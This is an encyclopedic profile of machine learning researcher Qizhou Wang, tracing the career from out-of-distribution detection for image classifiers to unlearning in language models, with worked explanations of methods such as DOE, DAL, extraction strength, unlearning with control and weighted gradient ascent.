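# Qizhou Wang: Research Career from Out-of-Distribution Detection to Unlearning in Language Models

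## Education, posts and collaborators

Qizhou Wang is a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) in Tokyo, the artificial intelligence centre of the Japanese research institute RIKEN. Wang received a doctorate in computer science from Hong Kong Baptist University (HKBU) in 2025. Much of Wang's earlier work is on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which is recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes in a model's training data, so that the model can decline to classify them. Since 2024 Wang has worked mainly on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, and above all on LLM unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove chosen knowledge without affecting the rest of its behaviour.

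On a personal home page, Wang describes a broader current interest in post-training, the work developers do on a language model after its first long training run on raw text. Newer projects listed there deal with memory for AI agents, models that take in very long texts, and "vibe coding", in which people have a model write software from plain-language requests. Only the home page lists the whole career. Institutions confirm the doctorate and current job, and papers support most of the rest, but Wang is the only source for a few items.

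### The career and the evidence for it

The earliest of those few is an award for an outstanding undergraduate thesis from Nanjing University of Science and Technology (NJUST) in 2021. Wang's list of posts starts with the doctorate and has no entry for NJUST, but the connection is well supported. *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise via a Universal Probabilistic Model* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2021), from January of that year, lists Wang under both NJUST's School of Computer Science and Engineering and HKBU's computer science department. Its corresponding authors were Chen Gong of NJUST and Bo Han of HKBU, so Wang was working with Han, the future doctoral supervisor, before leaving Nanjing or very soon after.

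Wang dates the doctorate to 2021–25. HKBU's thesis record shows that the university awarded it on 27 June 2025 for Wang's *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning via Detection and Removal of Harmful Outputs* (2025). The record lists Han as the only supervisor, and its keywords are trustworthy machine learning, out-of-distribution detection and large language model unlearning. The best evidence for the start date is a June 2021 paper, *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which gives HKBU as Wang's only affiliation. Feng Liu, a frequent co-author at the University of Melbourne, lists Wang among the alumni in TMLR Group's *Research Group* as a doctoral student of both Han and Zhen Fang who then went to RIKEN AIP.

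Wang made two research visits during the doctorate. One was to RIKEN AIP in Tokyo in 2024, hosted by Masashi Sugiyama and Gang Niu. A footnote in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) attributes that work to an internship there. The other was a remote visit to Kilian Weinberger at Cornell University. Wang dates it to 2025, and a footnote in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) links that paper to the visit. The paper was out by February 2025, so the collaboration probably began before that year. Neither footnote is confirmation from the institution, but Sugiyama co-authored the earlier paper and Weinberger the later one, and each would presumably have noticed a false claim about the visit.

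Wang's current post at RIKEN began in 2026, though the month is less certain. In April Wang announced getting a Japanese visa "after a year of waiting", which may well explain the gap after the doctorate. RIKEN's listings fit a start in spring or summer. A March 2026 poster for the *Imperfect Information Learning Team* from RIKEN AIP (2026) listed eight members, but not Wang, and the team's page on RIKEN's website still did not list Wang at the end of April. By August that website listed Wang as a postdoctoral researcher on the team, and RIKEN AIP's separate site did the same in September.

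In April 2026, the Hong Kong member list in TMLR Group's *Research Group* still showed Wang as a doctoral student, ten months after HKBU had awarded the degree. The entry was almost certainly out of date. In September 2026, *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave Wang both RIKEN and HKBU affiliations and a RIKEN email address. Wang reports no HKBU post after the doctorate. The most likely explanation is a continuing tie to Han's group, since Han appears on the same paper under the same two institutions.

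Other researchers share Wang's name. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2021 article on OOD detection, written with Sarah Erfani, Christopher Leckie and Michael Houle, among Wang's papers with Han and Gong. The article is probably by a namesake, since Wang does not list it and none of the three is otherwise known to have written with Wang, although the topic fits Wang's research.

### The groups in Hong Kong and Tokyo

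Han directs the Trustworthy Machine Learning and Reasoning (TMLR) Group, where Wang did the doctorate. (The group is unrelated to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which has the same abbreviation.) *Trustworthy and Efficient Learning and Reasoning Algorithms, Theories and Systems* describes the group as partly online, with members in Hong Kong, Melbourne, Shanghai, Nottingham and Sydney. The group studies what happens to machine learning when its usual assumptions fail because some labels are wrong, someone tampers with the inputs, or the data in use no longer resemble the training data. Han's overview, *Research (Selected Topics)*, lists OOD detection under robustness, security and privacy, and unlearning under foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs. Wang's move from OOD detection to unlearning therefore followed the direction of the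 group as a whole.

Sugiyama's Imperfect Information Learning Team designs algorithms that learn accurately from poor or scarce information, and studies their theory, because collecting large amounts of good data is often impractical. The team's examples of imperfect information include noisy labels (some are wrong), partial labels (several candidates, one of them right) and distribution shift, where the data change between training and use. Language models were added later. RIKEN AIP's current description of the team lists building foundation models among the applications, which is the closest it comes to Wang's current subject, unlearning in language models.

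The two groups have been close for years. According to Hong Kong Baptist University, Han was a postdoctoral fellow at RIKEN AIP in 2019–2020 and is now a visiting scientist in Sugiyama's team. Feng Liu and Tongliang Liu, two more of Wang's regular co-authors, are also visiting scientists there. RIKEN has also funded joint work. Han's *RIKEN Collaborative Research Fund* lists a project called "New Directions in Trustworthy Machine Learning", with imperfect data as its theme. In October 2023 TMLR Group announced a joint workshop of HKBU and RIKEN AIP. Wang had already published with Sugiyama and Niu in 2021, so the 2024 visit and the 2026 post appear to build on an existing connection.

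### Senior collaborators and service

Han co-authored 17 of the 19 papers that Wang selects for the home page. They range from work on label noise in 2021 to unlearning and preference optimisation (training a model on people's choices between answers) in 2025 and 2026. HKBU also lists a "Wang, Q." as co-investigator on Han's 2024–26 project on learning from graph data that differ from the training data. This is very likely Qizhou Wang, because the other names listed match Han's doctoral students at the time.

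Tongliang Liu of the University of Sydney comes next, with eight of the 19 papers. These cover label noise, adversarial training (making a model withstand inputs altered to fool it), OOD detection and the evaluation of unlearning. Chen Gong's five papers are all on Wang's older topics of label problems, adversarial training and OOD detection. Feng Liu also has five, starting with one on adversarial training, followed by three on OOD and one on an unlearning method in 2025.

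Sugiyama and Niu both co-wrote the 2021 adversarial training paper, a 2025 study of preference optimisation and a conference paper on unlearning in stages. Niu also co-wrote the 2021 label noise paper, and Sugiyama the 2024 evaluation paper. Niu holds a permanent senior post in Sugiyama's team. Zhen Fang, now at the University of Technology Sydney, worked with Wang on OOD detection in 2023 and on unlearning in 2026. Jianing Zhu was a fellow doctoral student under Han and co-wrote the evaluation paper and a later one on memory for AI agents. Weinberger co-wrote only one paper with Wang, which examines unlearning through gradients.

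Wang began by reviewing for the main machine learning conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR) and several journals; TMLR Group mentions Wang as an ICML reviewer as early as July 2021. In 2026 Wang reported joining the editorial board of the *Machine Learning* journal and becoming an area chair for the position paper track at NeurIPS. An area chair oversees the reviews of a batch of submissions and recommends which to accept. Wang was also a teaching assistant on five HKBU courses and helped present a tutorial on OOD data at the AAAI conference in January 2026.

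### OOD detection and unlearning in plain terms

A phone app that names mushrooms from photographs might be trained on a hundred species. If a walker photographs a species outside the hundred, the app cannot answer "something else". It has to divide a total confidence of one among the hundred names, and it may well pick an edible species with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection adds a check before the answer, so that the app can report that the mushroom is unfamiliar. In *Watermarking for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) write that models in safety-critical uses should make reliable predictions on familiar inputs and no prediction on others.

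The usual check is short. A scoring function *s* turns the model's output for an input *x* into one number, for instance the highest probability that the model assigns to any class. The system then compares the number with a threshold τ:

- if *s*(*x*) ≥ τ, it treats the input as familiar and lets the prediction stand;
- if *s*(*x*) < τ, it treats the input as OOD and declines.

The difficulty lies in the score, because neural networks can assign high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data, so the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Raising the threshold then catches more strange mushrooms but also rejects more ordinary ones.

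OOD detection of this kind can leave the trained model alone. Unlearning changes it, and to follow how, a reader needs two terms from ordinary training. The *loss* is a number for how badly a model does on an example. For a language model with weights θ (its billions of adjustable numbers), a prompt *x* and a correct continuation *y*, it is

ℓ(*y* | *x*; θ) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*; θ),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to *y*. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. The *gradient* of the loss has one entry for each weight, and the entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Training moves all the weights a small step against the gradient, which lowers the loss, and repeats this a great many times. A step along the gradient has the opposite effect and makes the text less likely.

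Suppose a chatbot's training text included a web page with a woman's home address, and she asks the company to remove it. Deleting the page doesn't change the model, because its weights already hold what it learned from the page. Training a new model without the page would work, but Yang and colleagues note that doing this for every request is often too expensive. Unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. The passages with her address are the *targeted data*, and everything else the model learned from is *non-targeted*.

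*Removal* means that the chatbot can no longer supply the address, even when someone rewords the question, and *retention* means that it still answers other questions as well as it did before. Wang, Zhou and colleagues illustrate both goals with two questions on the poster for their gradient paper. One asks for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi on a given date, and the other asks for the capital of Japan. The original model answers both. After unlearning, the model replies that the author's name is not mentioned, but it still gives Tokyo as the capital.

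It is easy to remove the address by reducing the model to gibberish, or to preserve everything else by leaving the model unchanged. Doing both is harder because the same weights serve both kinds of data, so a step that removes the address can also damage unrelated answers.

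## Doctoral work on unfamiliar and unreliable data, 2021–2024

Most of Wang's papers from these years are about image classifiers. The two earliest, both from 2021, deal with unreliable training data, and most of the others deal with OOD detection.

### Wrong labels, altered images and misleading cues

People mislabel some images more often than others. They are more likely to label a husky as "wolf", for example, if the photograph is blurred. In the label noise paper, from the AAAI conference, Wang and colleagues sort images into confusing and unconfusing ones and use a probabilistic model built from neural networks to relate each wrong label to its image. They fit the model by alternating optimisation, which updates one part while holding the rest fixed, and report significant gains over earlier methods on both artificial and real label errors.

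The second paper is on adversarial training, in which an attack algorithm makes small changes to each training image to fool the model, and the model then trains on the altered images. Networks lack the capacity to fit every altered image equally well, so an earlier method, GAIRAT, gives more weight to images near the boundary between two classes, where attacks succeed most easily. It estimates how near an image is by counting the steps an attack needs to fool the model. Wang and colleagues found this count unreliable. For one image, the standard attack still had not fooled the model after 50 steps, but a variant with momentum and better-chosen step sizes did so at step 15.

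Their replacement is the probabilistic margin, the model's probability for the true class minus its probability for the most likely wrong class. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the margin is 0.2. At 0.5 each it is zero and the image lies on the boundary, while a negative margin means that the model already gets the image wrong. Each image's weight is proportional to

sigmoid(−γ(margin − β)),

an S-shaped curve that gives large weights to small margins. Here β sets where the weights start to drop and γ how sharply. Early in training all weights are equal, because the margins of a barely trained network mean little. GAIRAT had improved on plain adversarial training against one standard attack and fallen well below it against another, called CW. Wang and colleagues report that weighting by margin beat the leading methods against a range of attacks.

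In 2024 Wang returned to misleading data with *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, a NeurIPS paper written with Yong Lin, Ludwig Schmidt, Tong Zhang and others. It examines how robust CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, are to spurious features. These features tend to accompany a class without defining it, as grass accompanies cows, and a model that relies on the grass may fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Unlike in OOD detection, the class is familiar and only the cue is misleading.

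### Scores and how to grade them

Besides the highest class probability, a common score for OOD detection is the free energy score. It uses the logits, which are the raw numbers *f*₁(*x*), *f*₂(*x*) and so on that the network produces before converting them into probabilities:

*s*(*x*) = log Σₖ exp *f*ₖ(*x*).

The conversion to probabilities keeps only the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and −8, but their free energy scores are about 10 and 2, so the score reflects the second input's much weaker response.

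Researchers can evaluate a score without first choosing a threshold by using two measures, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so higher is better.

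Suppose a tester shows the mushroom app 20 photographs of known species and 10 of unknown species. If a threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 known photographs also accepts 3 of the 10 unknown ones, the FPR95 is 30%. To calculate the AUROC, the tester pairs every known photograph with every unknown one. If the known photograph scores higher in 180 of the 200 pairs, the AUROC is 90%. A useless score would have an FPR95 of about 95% and an AUROC of about 50%. As here, a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still accept nearly a third of the dangerous cases.

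### One pattern for every image

Wang's first OOD paper, on watermarking, describes a method that changes the classifier's input but not its weights. It builds on earlier findings that adding a fixed pattern to every input can make a trained network perform a new task. Wang and colleagues look for a pattern *w*, the same size as the images, that makes familiar images score high while everything else still scores low.

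They have no unfamiliar images to learn from, so they use the pattern itself, with random noise ε added, as an input with nothing familiar in it. The objective is to choose *w* to minimise

Σᵢ ℓ_in(*x*ᵢ + *w*) + β Σⱼ ℓ_out(εⱼ + *w*).

The first term is small when watermarked training images score high, and the second is small when the noisy watermark alone scores low. For the highest-probability score, ℓ_in is the ordinary classification loss, and ℓ_out is smallest when the model spreads its confidence evenly over all classes. At test time the system adds *w* to each image and computes the score as before.

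The familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which hold small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and from ImageNet, with 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar ones came from five other collections, including house numbers, textures and scenes. The baseline was the same classifier and score without a watermark. Average FPR95, in per cent, changed as follows:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
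|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 55.7 → 42.9 | 83.0 → 80.0 | 54.9 → 40.5 |
| Free energy | 37.7 → 23.7 | 81.6 → 77.1 | 52.7 → 43.2 |

The gain on CIFAR-100 is slight, and the detector there still accepts more than three quarters of unfamiliar images. On ImageNet, the watermark for the highest-probability score raised FPR95 on house numbers from 28.5% to 44.6%, a failure that does not show in the averages. A watermark also does not carry over to other data. When Wang and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 watermark for CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 94.8%, about what a random score would get. The method is also sensitive to its settings. One extreme value in the optimiser gave an FPR95 of 60.0% on CIFAR-10, worse than with no watermark.

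### Learning from outliers

The later papers retrain the classifier, and most of them start from outlier exposure (OE), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019. OE trains the classifier on familiar images as usual and also on a collection of outliers, for which it learns to spread its confidence evenly over the classes. OE works well, but the outliers used in training always differ somewhat from those that appear in use.

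A simulation by Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *W-DOE*, shows that a detector misses more real outliers when its training outliers lie further from the familiar inputs than the real ones do. Familiar inputs are numbers scattered around −2.5 and real outliers are scattered around 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the training outliers centre on 1.5, the best boundary between them and the familiar inputs is halfway, at −0.5, and the detector misses about 2% of the real outliers. If they centre on 2.5, the boundary moves to 0 and the detector misses about 16%. At 3.5 it misses half, even though it is perfect on its training data in all three cases.

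Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, try to close this gap by making new outliers out of old ones, without generating any images. Their method, distributional-agnostic outlier exposure (DOE), rests on one line of algebra. If a layer multiplies its input *z* by weights *W*, then

[*W*(*I* + α*A*)]*z* = *W*[(*I* + α*A*)*z*],

where *I* is the identity matrix and *A* a chosen change. Changing the weights has the same effect as keeping them and changing the input. A model that trains on its old outliers with disturbed weights is therefore in effect training on different outliers, and the layers of a deep network can compound the change.

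DOE looks for the disturbance *P* that hurts most. It minimises

*L*_in(*W*) + λ max over ‖*P*‖ ≤ 1 of [*L*_out(*W* + α*P*) − min over *W*′ of *L*_out(*W*′ + α*P*)],

where *L*_in is the loss on familiar images and *L*_out the loss on outliers. The bracket is a regret, meaning the model's loss minus the lowest loss that any weights could reach. Wang and colleagues prefer regret to plain loss because some outliers are hard for every model, and training on those would be wasted effort. Computing it exactly is too expensive, so they estimate it from the size of a gradient and take one search step per batch.

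With Tiny ImageNet as the training outliers, DOE cut FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from OE's 45.7% to 25.4%. On ImageNet, with outliers from a larger version of ImageNet, it cut FPR95 from 73.8% to 59.8%, which still leaves most unfamiliar images undetected. Randomly disturbing the weights lowered the CIFAR-100 figure to about 33%, so searching for the worst disturbance accounts for only about seven points of the improvement. Outliers that resemble the familiar data remained difficult to detect. A CIFAR-10 model trained with DOE accepted 41.6% of CIFAR-100 images as familiar, compared with 53.6% for OE.

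DOE limits the size of the weight change but not how far the imagined outliers drift from the real ones. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set that limit directly. They measure the gap between two collections by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that one would have to move the points of one collection to turn it into the other. Their method, distributional-augmented OOD learning (DAL), trains against the worst distribution within a radius ρ of the available outliers:

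minimise *L*_in(*W*) + α max over *D*′ within ρ of *L*_out(*W*; *D*′).

No one can search all such distributions, but a known theorem reduces the problem to moving each outlier separately and charging for the distance. DAL does this on the network's internal features, with ten search steps per batch. The theory then bounds the extra error on unseen outliers by

α*L* · max(*d* − ρ, 0) + sampling error,

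where *d* is the distance between the training outliers and the real ones and *L* says how fast the loss can change. Plain OE corresponds to ρ = 0. In the simulation with training outliers at 3.5, a radius of 0.9 shifts the boundary from 0.5 to −0.4, and the share of missed outliers drops from half to about 4%.

Too large a radius can hurt performance, because the model must then handle more kinds of outlier at once and may fit none of them well. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, training could fail with a radius of 100 and large search steps, and reducing the radius to 0.5 fixed this. With the default settings and outliers from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, DAL cut FPR95 on CIFAR-100 to 29.7%, from 43.1% with OE. The gain was larger on house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 46.7% to 19.4%, than on scenes, where it fell from 54.3% to 49.4%.

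### W-DOE and a fairer comparison

W-DOE, the journal version of DOE, adds a Wasserstein constraint like DAL's. DAL moves each outlier's features separately and adjusts its distance penalty as it goes to keep the average move near the chosen radius. W-DOE instead finds one perturbation of the model's weights for all outliers, using a single step per batch and a running average, and its penalty is fixed in advance. It also keeps DOE's regret, whereas DAL uses plain loss. Wang and colleagues report better results for W-DOE than for DAL on the CIFAR tests.

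The more informative comparison in that paper is with OE and DOE. DOE and W-DOE use the highest logit as their score, and in this comparison OE does too. The results are averaged over five runs and appear in the last row below, after those from the two earlier papers. Each cell shows FPR95 in per cent on CIFAR-10, then on CIFAR-100.

| Tests | Training outliers | OE | DOE | DAL | W-DOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
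| DOE paper | Tiny ImageNet | 12.4 / 45.7 | 5.2 / 25.4 | – | – |
| DAL paper | 80 Million Tiny Images | 4.7 / 43.1 | 4.0 / 41.0 | 2.7 / 29.7 | – |
| W-DOE paper, same score | Tiny ImageNet | 6.0 / 35.2 | 5.6 / 26.5 | – | 4.8 / 23.6 |

DOE's lead over OE fell from seven points in the first paper to less than half a point in the last on CIFAR-10, and from 20 points to about nine on CIFAR-100. The test sets differ a little, but part of the original gain probably came from the score rather than the training. DOE also gained very little over OE in the DAL paper, which used different outliers. W-DOE's improvement on CIFAR-100 is the most reliable of these gains.

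Wang and colleagues also present W-DOE as a fix for DOE's unstable training. Their results support this only weakly, since the standard deviation across the five CIFAR-100 runs was 0.94 for W-DOE, compared with 0.98 for DOE and 0.25 for OE.

W-DOE is vulnerable to familiar images contaminating the outlier collection, which is likely when images are gathered in bulk. In the harder of two tests, it beat both OE and WOOD, a method designed for this problem, at 10% and 20% contamination, but fell behind WOOD from 30%. At 50%, its FPR95 was 60.9%, worse than plain OE's 56.5%, although according to the paper's text it still beats OE at high contamination.

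All of these methods need a collection of outliers. *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses the case where none is available and a generator must produce them. A generator trained only on familiar images tends to produce more of the same, so a supposed outlier may well show a horse when "horse" is one of the classes. To work despite such errors, the paper's method, ATOL, divides the generator's input space into two separate regions, treats images from one as familiar and images from the other as unfamiliar, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. It also trains the classifier to represent the generated familiar images like real ones, so that this distinction carries over to real images. Compared with an earlier generator-based method, ATOL lowered FPR95 by 12 points on CIFAR-10, 18 on CIFAR-100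 and 21 on ImageNet.

### What detection can and cannot learn

These scores show what worked on image classifiers from 2022 to 2025 and do not represent the current state of the art. The approach is still in use. *AOE* (2026) keeps outlier exposure but recalibrates its labels, which otherwise spread every outlier evenly over the familiar classes. Wang is a co-author of another 2026 paper, *On the Two Facets to Conquer Wild Out-of-distribution Detection*.

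Better training cannot remove all of the difficulty. In 2022 Zhen Fang, Han and others asked whether a detector can learn to recognize out-of-distribution inputs at all. When training includes no outliers, success depends on conditions that Wang and colleagues call strong. One condition, which Zheng and colleagues build into ATOL, is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs must not overlap, because no detector can tell which group an image belongs to if it could equally belong to either.

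Training on outliers makes detection more likely to succeed, but the guarantee weakens as the real outliers get further from the training ones. A large enough radius would cover that distance, but nobody knows the distance before the real outliers appear. In practice, DAL and W-DOE tune their settings on held-out familiar images and training outliers, which cannot be used to measure how far away the real ones will be.

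## The move to language model unlearning, 2024–2025

The title of Wang's thesis describes the two halves of the doctorate together as the "detection and removal of harmful outputs". The title dates from 2025, by which time most of the work on both was done, so it does not explain why Wang took up unlearning. The papers on the two subjects also share a technical pattern. Outlier exposure has separate losses for familiar images and outliers, and many of the unlearning methods Wang studied have separate terms for targeted and non-targeted data.

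In their first unlearning paper, released in June 2024, Wang and colleagues warn that models trained on web text can memorise and repeat private, copyrighted or harmful material. In the second, on unlearning objectives, they also cite people's right to be forgotten and the misuse of models for illegal activities as reasons for unlearning. They consider unlearning less resource-intensive than training the model to give better answers, which can also require carefully made examples. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists much the same purposes: privacy, copyright and safety. Both of Wang's papers appeared at the 2025 ICLR conference.

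### TOFU and the basic methods

Unlearning is hard to test on real facts because nobody can be sure where else they appear in a model's training text. TOFU, a benchmark that Pratyush Maini and colleagues released in 2024, avoids this problem by using fictional authors. GPT-4 generated 200 of them, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then have it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They can also train a second model on only the remaining pairs to see how a model behaves without the targeted data.

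Gradient ascent (GA) minimises log *p*(*y* | *x*; θ) on the targeted answers, which is ordinary training in reverse. A logarithm has no lowest value, so GA has no natural stopping point and can go on damaging the model. Gradient difference (GD) adds a retention term and minimises

−ℓ(targeted) + λ ℓ(non-targeted),

where λ sets how much retention counts. A variant called KL instead penalises the model when its probabilities on non-targeted data drift away from the original ones.

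Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, comes from a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected half. If *p*₀ is the original model's probability for a targeted answer and *p* the current one, NPO minimises

(2/β) log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β).

NPO's gradient is GA's gradient multiplied by a weight, 2*p*^β / (*p*^β + *p*₀^β). The weight starts at 1 and, with β = 0.5, falls to 0.18 when *p* is a hundredth of *p*₀, so NPO slows down as unlearning proceeds.

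### Extraction strength

A model can refuse a question and still hold the answer, and a score that registers only the refusal would count this as successful unlearning. In the evaluation paper, Wang and colleagues looked for a score that is harder to fool. Their five candidates work with tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes:

- perplexity, which is high when the model finds the correct answer unlikely;
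- ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's wording and the correct answer;
- exact memorization, the share of tokens that the model gets right when it has the correct ones before them;
- KL divergence, the distance between the model's probabilities before and after unlearning;
- extraction strength (ES), which they credit to a 2021 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on extracting training data from language models.

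Wang and colleagues computed the scores before and after four kinds of stress test: hostile prompts, readings from the model's inner layers, a little retraining, and random noise in the text. The tests covered two models, three proportions of targeted data and four unlearning methods. Because a stress test may shift every score, they checked only whether the scores before and after remained linearly correlated. If they do, the model that looked best unlearned before the test still looks best after it. ES performed best overall. ROUGE-L was the least reliable after retraining, and the perplexity scores on non-targeted data were negatively correlated in the inner-layer test.

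For an answer of *T* tokens,

ES = 1 − *k*/*T*,

where *k* is the smallest number of opening tokens that someone must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. Take the answer "She grew up in Karachi and later studied geology abroad", and count each of its ten words as one token. A model that recites it from the question alone has *k* = 0 and an ES of 1. Suppose that after unlearning the model names the wrong city, but finishes the sentence correctly once it has "She grew up in Karachi". Then *k* = 5 and ES is 0.5. If no opening short of the whole answer is enough, ES is 0.

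The correlation test measures only consistency, so a metric can pass it and still be wrong. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) therefore tested 12 metrics on models whose knowledge they had controlled. They trained 30 models on the targeted TOFU facts, in varied formats, and 30 on similar data without those facts, then measured how well each metric told the two groups apart. They also took about 400 unlearned models, excluded those that were badly damaged or had not unlearned enough, and checked whether each metric's results held up under retraining and under reduced numerical precision of the weights. ES had the best combined score, 0.85 out of 1, followed by exact memorization with 0.80. TOFU's own truth ratio was better than ES at telling the groups apart, scoring 0.95 against 0.92, but ES held up much better under retraining.

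ES also has a flaw, which Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) describe in *Learning What to Forget*. If the model writes the whole sentence about Karachi correctly but ends with "overseas" instead of "abroad", it will make the same mistake after any correct opening, so its ES is 0 even though it has revealed the city. In one of their comparisons, the method FUNDIAL almost matched their own on ES (0.712 against 0.717 for the gap between retained and targeted data), but did less than half as well when a language model judged the answers by meaning. A low ES on targeted data is therefore weak evidence of removal unless a check on meaning supports it.

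### Unlearning with control

Even with a sound metric, it is hard to compare a method that removes more with one that retains more. Unlearning with control (UWC) first brings retention to a similar level for every method. It does this by model mixing, which averages each weight before and after unlearning:

θ_mixed = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after.

At α = 0 the mixture is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the unlearned one. In the calibration step, the evaluator finds the largest α at which ES on non-targeted data stays above a chosen share of its original value. The assessment step measures that mixture's ES on targeted data, and the method with the lowest score ranks best. Wang and colleagues found that mixing changed the scores smoothly and required no new training. Adjusting each method's own settings could in principle serve the same purpose, but they found that small changes in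 settings had large and erratic effects.

The table shows ES on targeted data after calibration for Llama-2-7B. The RMU method pushes the model's internal activity on targeted text towards a random direction.

| Method | 1% targeted | 5% targeted | 10% targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.804 | 0.774 | 0.831 |
| GA | 0.133 | 0.703 | 0.492 |
| GD | 0.029 | 0.339 | 0.098 |
| KL | 0.052 | 0.095 | 0.279 |
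| NPO | 0.254 | 0.110 | 0.370 |
| RMU | 0.509 | 0.403 | 0.753 |

At 10%, GD left much less of the targeted knowledge than NPO, although many researchers had regarded GA and its variants, such as GD, as ineffective. The order changed at 5%, where NPO lowered the score to 0.110 and plain GA removed almost nothing once mixing had restored retention. On reworded questions at 5%, GA's score rose from 0.413 before unlearning to 0.477 after it.

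The calibration was looser than the procedure suggests. The default for Llama-2-7B allows a 5% loss of retention, which would set the minimum at about 0.79, but the mixtures in the table scored between 0.70 and 0.79 on non-targeted data. GD and NPO both scored 0.777 in the 10% test, so that comparison is fair. In the 5% test, GA kept 0.778 and NPO only 0.721, which allowed NPO to remove more. The ranking also depends on the model. On the smaller Phi-1.5, plain GA scored 0.249, NPO 0.350 and GD 0.494 in the 10% test.

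Wang and colleagues also used UWC to test simple training adjustments. They recommend temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With KL at 10% on Llama-2-7B, it cut ES on targeted data from 0.279 to 0.073. Retention also dropped, from 0.777 to 0.685, so some of that gain probably came from looser calibration.

### The G-effect

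UWC ranks methods but does not explain the ranking. For that, the gradient paper compares the direction in which a method moves the weights with the direction that would hurt the model on given data. Let *R* be the model's loss on those data and *L* the quantity that the method minimises. One step of size η changes the weights from θ to θ − η∇*L*. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

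*R*(θ − η∇*L*) − *R*(θ) ≈ −η ∇*R* · ∇*L*.

The G-effect is the dot product ∇*R* · ∇*L*, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. Because of the minus sign, a negative G-effect means the loss goes up. A good unlearning step has a strongly negative G-effect on targeted data and one of zero or more on non-targeted data.

In a toy model with two weights, let the gradient of the loss be (3, 4) on targeted data and (3, 0) on non-targeted data. GA minimises the negative of the targeted loss, so ∇*L* is (−3, −4). Its G-effects are

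- targeted: (3, 4) · (−3, −4) = −9 − 16 = −25;
- non-targeted: (3, 0) · (−3, −4) = −9.

With a step size of 0.01, the targeted loss rises by about 0.25 and the non-targeted loss by about 0.09. The non-targeted loss rises only because the step changes the first weight, which both kinds of data use. A method with ∇*L* = (0, −4) would not change that weight, and its G-effects would be −16 and 0. Removal without damage is therefore possible in principle, as long as the two gradients do not point the same way.

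The approximation fails over long distances, so Wang and colleagues recompute the G-effect as unlearning proceeds. They tracked GA for about 60 steps on Llama-2-7B, targeting 5% of TOFU. The effect on targeted data fell from near zero to about −350,000, and the effect on non-targeted data followed a similar path, so GA harmed performance on data the model should have kept about as much as on the targeted data, or more. The changes were largest in the layers near the input, where the researchers believe general knowledge is stored. NPO's effects were much smaller on both kinds of data.

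### Weighted gradient ascent

The cause of GA's excessive unlearning is visible in its formula. For a single token with probability *p*, the gradient of log *p* is

(1/*p*) ∇*p*.

The factor 1/*p* is about 1.1 when *p* = 0.9 and 10 when *p* = 0.1. GA therefore updates the model most strongly on tokens it has already made unlikely, where little is left to remove, and each update also changes weights that the model uses for other answers.

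Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) multiplies each token's contribution by *p*^α and treats this weight as a constant when computing the gradient. This changes the factor 1/*p* to *p*^α/*p* = *p*^(α−1). At α = 1, the weight cancels 1/*p*, so both tokens get a factor of 1. At α = 5, the setting for the 1% and 5% tests, the factor is 0.66 for *p* = 0.9 and 0.0001 for *p* = 0.1, so WGA nearly stops lowering a token's probability once the token is unlikely. Wang and colleagues compare this to early stopping.

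NPO also limits unlearning, but it applies one weight to the whole answer. According to the G-effect analysis, that weight tends to favour answers whose removal does little harm elsewhere, though these answers also tend to contribute less to removal. Token-wise NPO applies the same formula to each token separately. The results below are for Llama-2-7B with 10% targeted. All the methods included a KL retention term. The scores come from the unlearned models without mixing, so they are not comparable with those in the UWC table.

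| Method | ES, non-targeted (higher is better) | ES, targeted (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.828 | 0.831 |
| GA | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| NPO | 0.130 | 0.139 |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.453 | 0.019 |
| WGA | 0.664 | 0.029 |

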